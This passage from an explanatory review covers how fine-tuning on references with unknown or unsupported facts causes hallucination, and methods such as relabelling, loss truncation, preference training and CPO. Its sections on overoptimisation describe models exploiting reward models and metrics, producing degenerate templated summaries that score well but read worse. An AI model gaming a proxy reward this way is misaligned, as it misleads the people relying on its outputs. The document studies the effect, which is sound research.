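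In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all the questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary model. Relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers much more than correct ones, which is a good trade for medical advice but perhaps not for a quiz.

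The experiment covered one model and answers of a few words, but it was influential. Meta's Llama 3 developers applied the idea in 2024 by keeping fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model already knew.

### Changing the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions the model can't answer. Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches a model one "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar. It is the distribution P, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

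P_unf = argmin over P of Σ loss(P, reference)

With SFT, P_unf is the mix of answers in those examples. For Halvorsen and others like her, it would be the distribution of birth dates in the references.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one set, and were half B and half C in the other. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards B and C. This is strong evidence that a model responds to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that unfamiliar questions had in its fine-tuning data, because the two sets differed only in those answers.

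Kang and colleagues then relabelled trivia questions used for training. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions instead declined more often as familiarity fell. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were assigned to questions at random, and its rate of declining was unrelated to how familiar a question was. Admissions of ignorance in the references therefore have to match what the particular model doesn't know.

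The same thing happened with RL. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess on a question with four options scored −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when declining also lost 3 points, and to decline when declining scored 0.

A biography is harder to relabel than a trivia answer, since a good one keeps the facts the model knows and leaves out the rest. Kang and colleagues used RL for this, with a reward model to score the facts in each text. But a reward model can also lack the knowledge to check a claim. The first, trained on scored texts from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had seen many true claims that it couldn't verify, and it learned to rate unfamiliar claims too highly. Kang and colleagues got better results from a second reward model trained on Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false. With SFT on human-written texts, 47% of the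 facts in the model's biographies were true, compared with 53% after RL with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For film and book plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%.

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the stricter reward described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is less specific but much closer to the truth.

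### One speaker's style and 62 of his facts

The difference between learning someone's style and learning what they know is easiest to see when a model is trained on one person's words. Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024), in *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer questions as Elon Musk does in interviews. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights.

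The model needed little text to learn Musk's style. After one pass through 400 kilobytes of his interviews (roughly five hours, with about half the words his), it already sounded like him, but it often repeated itself endlessly. The researchers therefore collected 2 megabytes, about a day of interviews. GPT-3.5 then judged the tuned model's answers closer to Musk's style than the untuned model's by 383 to 293. Doubling the training text from 1 to 2 megabytes improved the style somewhat, and further passes made no clear difference.

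To test facts, Vyborov and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 62 facts from three recent interviews and turn them into questions. They trained one model only on older interviews and two others on both the older and recent ones, in different orders. The two models that had seen the recent interviews, which contained the answers, scored only 0.9 and 1.1 F1 points higher on facts, a gain the researchers put within the margin of error. That margin covers only the variation between repeated runs of the judge, and the choice of 62 questions adds more uncertainty.

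All three fine-tuned models beat the untuned one by 7 to 11 F1 points, and Vyborov and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised facts that Musk often repeats. This seems doubtful, because by their own counts the model trained on older interviews stated 50.0% of the facts in the reference answers, against 48.9% for the untuned model, and the two models whose training included the recent interviews stated slightly fewer than the untuned model. The F1 scores rose because the fine-tuned models made about half as many additional claims as the untuned model. They had probably learned to answer more briefly, as Musk does, so even this apparent gain in facts looks like a gain in style. Vyborov and colleagues recommend looking up rare facts instead of training on them.

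### Letting the model write the factual references

If the problem is that the references contain facts the model does not know, the model can write the references itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into claims and checks each against Wikipedia. The same model wrote some of the training texts with retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The last two rows use preference training.

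| Llama 2 7B | Claims supported | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| No training, with retrieval | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| Own more accurate texts preferred to its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| Texts written with retrieval preferred to its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

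The model trained on biographies written with retrieval was less accurate, even though those biographies were themselves more accurate. For SFT the gap is only 2.2 points on 183 people, which would be weak evidence alone. The effect is much clearer in preference training, which rewarded the model for sounding like a writer with access to Wikipedia. That model made at least 47% more false claims than the model in any other row. Something similar probably happened when Qwen trained on research plans written by a model that had seen the papers.

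The full method trains the larger Llama 2 70B and starts from 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. A model first sorts the instructions into those that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual instruction, Lin and colleagues find five similar ones and put them in the prompt with their human answers. The base model then writes ten answers, taking their form from the human examples and their content from what it learned in pretraining. SFT uses these answers for the factual instructions and the human answers for the rest. Preference training follows, with some pairs that reward helpfulness and others that reward accuracy, as judged by a fact-checker with retrieval.

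After the SFT stage, 49.5% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 44.7% for a model trained only on human answers. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time, so they were no less useful. But on one of the other two sets of factual questions, the share of supported claims didn't change.

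Fine-tuning a model on its own text leaves its mistakes in the training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) filters them by splitting the model's texts into claims and running a small classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate whether each claim is true. It removes the doubtful claims and merges the rest back into a text. Before fine-tuning, 29.6% of the claims in biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct were correct. Training on Wikipedia text raised this to 54.9%, and training on the filtered texts raised it to 76.6%.

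Much of the improvement over the untuned model came from writing less, since the biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10 and the tuned models declined more than a quarter of the requests. But the training texts contained the same number of claims in both conditions, so length doesn't explain why training on the model's own text worked better than training on Wikipedia's. Filtering the Wikipedia text to remove claims that the classifier marked as doubtful also helped, raising accuracy from 54.9% to 66.9%. This adapts Gekhman and colleagues' filtering to long texts, which they had left for later work.

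### Do newer models still forget?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested something close to the Halvorsen example. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a Qwen model about some of them before fine-tuning it to answer questions. When every training question about one attribute, such as birth year, concerned people unknown to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people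 it did know. Even a small number of unknown examples caused marked harm if the training set had no known examples of the same attribute. If it had some, the damage grew slowly until the unknown examples dominated. The overall share of unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues varied, may therefore matter less than whether the training set includes some known examples of each kind of fact.

Dang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored this attention and repaired much of the damage. However, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly solves the problem.

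Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model was learning to answer without using the facts it had already stored. The replication on Qwen and Llama tested this by teaching the model which countries a set of made-up places were in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If Gekhman's explanation were right, both kinds of name should do the same damage. But training on a million blended names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by between 0 and 4. The paper concludes that new facts overwrite old ones whose subjects have similar representations inside the model, so learning about Bergadena disturbs stored facts about Milan.

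That is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute the argument about guessing. The test questions covered places the model had known, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions a model never could answer. A model could also learn to guess only for places that look like codes, which this test would not detect. Both kinds of damage probably occur, and a developer who prevents the forgetting may still have a model that makes up dates of birth.

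### Learning new facts and keeping the old ones

In the same replication, self-distillation cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2. It penalised the model for moving away from the probabilities of an earlier copy, which had trained for one pass on known facts only and so had already learned the question format. The model scored less than 1.5 points below ordinary SFT on the new facts. So the linear drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues measured comes from the way the model learns new facts, and can largely be avoided. LoRA, tried at several sizes, did little better than ordinary SFT.

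Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found that style can interfere with teaching a model new facts. They first train a model on many paraphrases of the new material, which stores the facts but doesn't ensure that the model can produce them when asked. They then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer, here the reference, more likely and a rejected answer, here the model's own, less likely. In one of their datasets, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of these answers too, so it trains the model away from correct facts because of how they are worded.

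Their remedy is to have an LLM judge find the pairs that differ only in style, and then to reverse those pairs so that the model's own wording is preferred. If p is the share of pairs that differ in fact, each reversed pair gets the weight p/(1 − p). For example, if two of five pairs differ in fact and three only in style, the weight is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The two factual pairs push towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push away from it with a total strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. These pushes cancel, leaving only the push towards the correct facts. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

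On a test of facts that change over time, the resulting model was 98.2% accurate and gave the old or the new fact depending on the period in the question. Earlier methods that edit a model's weights directly got the old fact right about 2% of the time, though Yamamoto and Kawahara caution that the test procedures differed. The result concerns whether a model retains the older version of an updated fact, and is weaker evidence about unrelated knowledge or guessing.

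### Learning the form without the facts

Developers often want a model to learn an author's style without the facts in the text. One way to do this is to restrict which weights can change. In the replication on Qwen, training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, taught the model the question format but only 1% of the new facts. The model kept 93% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT. On 15,000 general instructions, a judge preferred its answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT and 38.8% for the untuned model, so the restriction lost some quality but kept most of the improvement.

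*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) instead uses two sets of LoRA weights. The first learns the facts in the training texts. The second then learns to write those texts with the first in place, so none of the facts are new to the model. Afterwards, the developer discards the first set and keeps the second. In the Halvorsen example, the model would know her birthday while it learned to write her biography, and would lose it once the first set was discarded.

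The method works even with biographies of invented people, so the developer can train several sets of fact weights that give the same person different birthdays. The developer then switches between these sets while training the writing weights. Memorising any one date doesn't help, so the writing weights have to learn to use whatever date the rest of the model supplies.

None of this gives the model a fact it lacks. The simplest way to do that is still to supply the fact when the model writes. In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, retrieval without any training raised Llama 2 7B from 39.1% to 55.4%, a larger gain than any of their training runs on that model achieved. *InstructReplay* (2026) still cites earlier evidence that retrieval adds facts more effectively than fine-tuning on raw documents.

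You can also combine retrieval with fine-tuning for style if the training examples have the same form as the later requests. Each input would include a passage with Halvorsen's date of birth, and the reference would use it. Copying the date from the passage is then the easiest way to lower the loss, so training reinforces copying. Some examples should have passages without a date and references that leave it out. If a reference gives a date that its passage doesn't contain, the model again has to guess.

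## Summaries whose references say more than the source

In several well-known summarisation datasets, the reference summaries contain facts that the source doesn't. A model trained on them can lower its loss on those facts only by guessing, and it then guesses when it summarises new articles too, even though the facts it needs are in its prompt. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns models that developers have since replaced, but it includes an unusually clear comparison between imitating references and training on people's preferences.

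### Opening sentences as summaries

BBC news articles begin with a sentence that introduces the story. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) presented XSum, a dataset of 226,711 of these articles that uses the opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the input. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, describe the task as answering their title's question in one sentence. They wanted a task that a system could not do well by copying sentences from the article.

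But the journalists didn't write the opening sentence to summarise the text that followed. Readers see it first, so a journalist who gives a full name or a date there doesn't need to repeat it. Cutting that sentence from the input can leave the reference with a fact that the input no longer mentions.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The reference says the election is in 2016, but the input doesn't give the year. A version of GPT fine-tuned on XSum also wrote "2016", presumably from what it had learned in pre-training. But in the same sentence it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was bidding to stand for Labour.

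To find out how common this is, Maynez and colleagues took 500 XSum articles and collected five summaries of each, the reference and the outputs of four models trained on XSum. Three annotators read each summary alongside the article and marked any words that the article didn't support. They also noted whether those words distorted something in the article or added something new. In the table, a summary counts as unsupported if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

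| Writer of the summary | ROUGE-1 | Unsupported | Distorts the article | Adds to the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalist (reference) | | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |
| Recurrent network | 30.0 | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% |
| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% |
| Transformer, no pre-training | 32.3 | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 38.4 | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% |

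The models added information nearly as often as the journalists did. Annotators checked the models' unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and only about one in nine of those from the pre-trained transformer were true. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' reference summaries were factual and did not check them.

They conclude that over 90% of the pre-trained model's hallucinations are false. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed it was. But even a much more generous count would leave most of the hallucinations false.

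The references can't be the only cause. The models distorted the article in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice as often as the journalists, so they also made mistakes that their training data rarely contained.

ROUGE correlated only weakly with whether a summary was supported by the article (0.16 to 0.20, depending on the version) and with whether it was true (at most 0.13). A classifier that estimates whether the article implies the summary did better, at 0.43 and 0.26. Maynez and colleagues used it to pick one of the four models' summaries for each article. This raised the share of supported summaries from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that a system could easily score well on such a classifier just by copying the article's first sentence.

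ROUGE was more useful for comparing whole systems than for judging single summaries, where a high score gave little reason to trust the summary. The pre-trained transformer had the highest ROUGE score and also the most summaries supported by the source. Pre-training improved both similarity to the references and factuality.

CNN/DailyMail, another collection of news articles, has the same problem as XSum. Its references are the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated these references 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the article's first three sentences 6.23. Part of the gap remained after adjusting for length. The researchers then looked at 20 articles where people had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 10 of them, the reference included information that wasn't in the article, and in 13 it left out a key point, often because the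 highlights assumed that the reader had seen the headline.

### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

A developer could try to find the bad references and leave them out. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposed using the model's own loss to find them, which requires no human grader or LLM judge.

Gigaword pairs the start of a news article with its headline. Of 300 headlines checked by hand, 35% contained facts that were not in the input. For example, one headline gives Thursday as the day a Microsoft upgrade becomes available, but the input gives no day. The average loss was 34.3 on headlines with new facts and 20.5 on the rest. Of the headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained new facts.

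The SFT loss has no upper limit, so a few references that the model finds almost impossible can have a large effect on training. Kang and Hashimoto would rather minimise the total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the model's text from the references. It is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and never exceeds 1, so a small share of bad references can only do limited damage. It is very hard to minimise directly, but the ordinary loss puts a ceiling on it. If you discard a share c of the references, the ceiling is

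(total variation)² ≤ ½ × KL(remaining references ‖ model) + 2c + c²

Suppose a model matches 80% of the references perfectly and gives the other 20% a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the full set is infinite, but its total variation distance is 0.2. Discarding the 20% lowers the KL-based upper bound on that distance from infinity to √0.44, or about 0.66.

The training procedure has three steps:

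1. Train on all the examples for a while in the usual way. Losses early in training reveal little about which references are bad, and even a bad reference can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold that a share c of them exceed.
3. Carry on training, but skip every example whose loss is above the threshold. Update the threshold every 10,000 examples.

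For headlines, Kang and Hashimoto set c, the fraction of examples discarded, to 0.6, far more than the 35% that contain new facts. At this value, 2c + c² is 1.56, so the mathematical guarantee is empty because the total variation distance can't exceed 1. Only the experiments can therefore support the method.

The results were fairly encouraging. On a scale based partly on human ratings, the quality of randomly sampled headlines rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while their diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. ROUGE-L was 23.2, compared with 22.8 for ordinary training with two common sampling methods.

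Kang and Hashimoto also asked crowdworkers how much of the information in each headline came from the article. For this test, they combined truncation with a filter on the outputs. They sampled many headlines for each article, kept the 10% with the lowest loss, and picked one of those at random. These headlines scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model with beam search, a standard method for finding likely outputs. The human headlines probably scored lower than the filtered ones because a third of them contain facts from outside the article.

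Nobody rated the factuality of headlines produced with only truncation or only the filter. The filter might account for much of the gain, because a model's most likely headlines tend to be safe. The filter also makes the headlines much more alike, reducing diversity to 0.12.

A headline can also have a high loss without being false or unsupported, because its wording is unusual or because it is long and the loss is summed over tokens. Truncation can therefore discard the examples most useful for training. The down-weighting of unlikely tokens in *On the Generalization of SFT* has the same weakness.

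### Correcting the references

Correcting a reference keeps its good parts. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried correcting the instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital write for patients going home. The model must explain the doctors' technical account of the hospital stay in plain language.

Two sixth-year medical students, both coauthors, compared 100 of the doctors' texts with the technical accounts and found 286 statements or words that the accounts didn't support, including 52 medical conditions. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most of the 286 aren't mistakes, since a doctor may know something from another part of the patient's notes or from a conversation just before the patient left. The students removed or replaced the unsupported material. Labelling took each of them 30 hours,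 plus six hours to settle their disagreements.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 70B with LoRA on the 100 original texts, and separately on the 100 corrected ones. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning, giving it five original texts in the prompt, five corrected ones, or none. The students labelled the summaries of 20 new patients without knowing which model had written them.

| Average per summary | Unsupported facts | Missing key facts | Jargon terms | Words |
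|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original texts | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2, corrected texts | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original texts | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five corrected texts | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Llama 2 produced about 40% fewer unsupported facts when trained on corrected references instead of the original ones, and it left out no more important facts. Its summaries contained more jargon, which matters in a text for patients. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, while unsupported single words barely changed. In one example, the model trained on the original references told a patient to increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, although the source gave no such dose. The model trained on corrected references told the patient to continue the usual medicines.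 Both models wrongly told the patient to keep taking antibiotics at home.

Twenty patients are too few to be sure of the reduction that Hegselmann and colleagues call strong. The number of unsupported facts varied so much between summaries that the difference of 1.05 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent. A reduction is plausible, and GPT-4 showed a similar but smaller one.

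GPT-4 left out the fewest key facts and used the least jargon when it was given no examples. Adding five of the doctors' texts made it slightly worse on both counts. The students also rated GPT-4's summaries above the doctors' own on all five qualities they scored, including fluency and simplicity. The accuracy comparison is unfair to the doctors, because the students could check the doctors' statements against only one section of the notes.

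Ranking the models by overlap with the doctors' texts gave almost the reverse order. A smaller model fine-tuned on 80,140 of those texts had the highest ROUGE-L, at 29.9, and GPT-4 with no examples had the lowest, at 21.5. The raters scored the smaller model's summaries about the same as the doctors' texts, so it seems to have imitated its references well, including their faults.

Correcting references by hand is practical for 100 texts, but not for 80,000. When asked to find the unsupported passages in the doctors' texts, GPT-4 found about a fifth of them, and only about a fifth of the passages it marked were unsupported. A newer model might do much better. But the two students, working independently, agreed on only about half of their labels, so even careful people find this hard.

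### Training on what people prefer

A developer can also stop treating the references as the target. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts, since people often end a long post there with a short summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models on them in the usual way. They then paid people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and collected about 65,000 judgements.

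The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, which reads a post x and a summary y and outputs a score r(x, y). It starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that produces a single number. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher, the reward model is giving it a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

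Unlike the SFT loss, the reward model's loss depends on which of two summaries is better. Swapping the roles of the people in a summary changes few words but reverses the meaning. When researchers did this, the larger reward model preferred the correct version 97% of the time.

The SFT model then learns by RL, with the reward model scoring its summaries. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ]

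where p is the probability under the model in training and p_SFT is the probability under the original SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. If β is 0.05 and the model now finds a summary 1,000 times as likely as the SFT model did, the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same few things every time. It also keeps the summaries similar to those that the reward model has learned to judge.

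People preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 65% after an adjustment for length. In detailed ratings, people gave the top overall score to 45% of its summaries, about twice the share for the references or for the SFT model of the same size. Its summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered, but they were also more accurate.

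This shows that people's preferences were a better training signal than these references, but not that training on preferences would beat SFT on excellent references. The comparison was uneven because the preference data took thousands of hours of work, while the references were whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would spend the same effort on writing better summaries for SFT, which they couldn't afford.

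*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested a version of that idea that needed only 100 pieces of written feedback from people. A model used the feedback to improve its draft summaries, and the researchers then fine-tuned a model on the improved versions. People preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the first drafts. Each figure has a margin of 5 points, but the model trained on improved drafts also won 57% of direct comparisons with the other model. So better references probably close part of the gap without RL.

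### Pushing a score too far

ROUGE can be a training target, just as a reward model can. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two using best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n summaries and the one that scores highest on a metric is selected. As n grows, the selected summary depends more on the metric and less on the model. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and asked people to compare the selected ones with the references. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller n than selecting by a reward model did, and its best result was much worse.

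ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When both summaries in a pair came from an SFT model, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from the preference-trained model, this fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

The probability that the SFT model gave to each summary was no more useful. SFT training raises this probability for the references, but in pairs from the preference-trained model, people preferred the more probable summary at most half the time. The larger reward model agreed with people 62% of the time. The SFT model's probability may therefore separate poor summaries from decent ones, but it can't identify the better of two good ones.

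Reward models also fail if a model optimises them hard enough. In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues gradually lowered β to let the model move further from the SFT model. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the summaries were worse when the reward model predicted that people would prefer them more.

In one Reddit post, a 28-year-old man living in San Jose said he wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summaries of other posts follow much the same template, with a run of question marks in the middle and a plea such as "pls halp" at the end. They still give the rough gist of each post.

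The plea may come from a bias in the reward model. Many Reddit posts and their summaries include requests for advice. The smaller of the two final reward models preferred the reference with "What should I do?" added about two times in three, even on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The overoptimised model had been trained against an earlier reward model of the same size. Reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version less often than human judges did.

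The final models stayed much closer to the SFT model. Their KL divergence from it was between 14 and 18, compared with 250 for the model that wrote about gymnastics.

### How overoptimisation scales

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

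The gold score followed two simple formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β. In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so that peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 outputs. With 60,000 outputs, quality would have fallen only from 1.25 to 1.16. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

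Proxies were safer to optimise when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting models.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made no difference to the best gold score at a given distance. It only made training settle earlier, so stopping sooner would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The finding fits the research-plan experiments, in which Goel and colleagues dropped the penalty, chose when to stop by checking rubric scores, and got better plans.

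Random error in the proxy can't explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. A fall requires another kind of error, such as a reward model giving high scores to odd text unlike its training data.

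The gold model stands in for human judges and was trained on human judgements in much the same way as the proxies. If all these models share a flaw, such as scoring confident but unsupported claims too highly, the gold score would keep rising while a careful reader's opinion fell. The experiment may therefore underestimate how soon optimisation starts to do harm.

Later work has found the same pattern in direct preference training, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit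 law relating that number to the damage, so a developer can't yet use their formulas to work out how many human judgements are enough.

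## Translations that are better than their references

Google's translation team ran into the limits of an overlap metric four years before Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE as a target for summaries. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network first trained on human translations in the usual way. That training doesn't teach a model to rank a nearly right translation above a hopeless one, so the team continued with RL, rewarding the model's own translations with a score called GLEU. GLEU is a relative of BLEU for single sentences, and equals the lower of n-gram precision and recall.

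For English to French, RL raised the BLEU score of eight combined models from 40.35 to 41.16. But when people fluent in both languages rated 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, the translations averaged 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after it. The human references averaged 4.82.

The team pointed out that 500 sentences may be too few to reveal the effect of such a small gain in BLEU. An older kind of system had scored 37.0 on BLEU and received a rating of 3.87. The neural models had gained 0.59 rating points along with their first 3.35 BLEU points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would raise the rating by about 0.14, which the raters could have missed. Still, the result made the team doubtful enough to leave RL out of its experiments on Google's production data.

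### Comparing references with machine translations

The human references in that test were clearly better than the machine's translations. By 2024 human references were no longer obviously better, and in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared them with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT on human translations. They used 2,009 sentences from the FLORES-200 dataset for each of ten directions, into and out of English, with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian as the other languages.

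Two learned metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored the translations. A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the scores people would give. These two compare a translation with its source, without a reference. Ito and colleagues note that the approach is common in translation because an annual contest keeps producing human ratings to learn from. The brackets in the table give the share of sentences on which a model outscored the reference.

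| Translation | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA | 88.33 (73%) | 92.68 (60%) | 85.62 (42%) | 93.07 (35%) |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 (79%) | 94.66 (54%) | 87.30 (49%) | 94.21 (38%) |

Both models' translations into English were clearly better than the references. For translations from English, the references were slightly better on average, but worse for a large minority of sentences.

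The into-English half is weaker evidence against the references than it looks, because the English "references" in FLORES are the original sentences, which translators put into the other languages. Xu and colleagues illustrate a flawed reference with "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which they fault for not spelling out that the CEP is an electoral council. GPT-4 wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time. But Michel Martelly was the president of Haiti, and the English sentence is about the fifth council of his presidency. The mistake is in the Chinese, which GPT-4 translated faithfully. A metric that compares GPT-4's sentence with the Chinese will reward it for reproducing the mistake.

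Test sets from the annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) avoid this problem because they start from text written in the source language. GPT-4 still scored higher than the references on the two metrics, by 0.4 to 3.6 points on average, so some references are probably worse than what a good model writes.

Xu and colleagues argue that SFT on such references limits a model to their quality, but the limit isn't strict. ALMA had learned from human translations, yet it scored above the references on the metrics when translating into English, on both FLORES and the WMT sets. As in the caption example, a model that always gives its most likely output avoids the rare faults in its references but reproduces the common ones.

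### Learning from two good translations

Xu and colleagues propose contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which starts from three translations of each sentence: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. CPO labels the translation with the highest average score on the two metrics as the best (y⁺) and the one with the lowest as the worst (y⁻), and drops the third. Even the worst is often a decent translation with a small omission.

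CPO modifies DPO, whose loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

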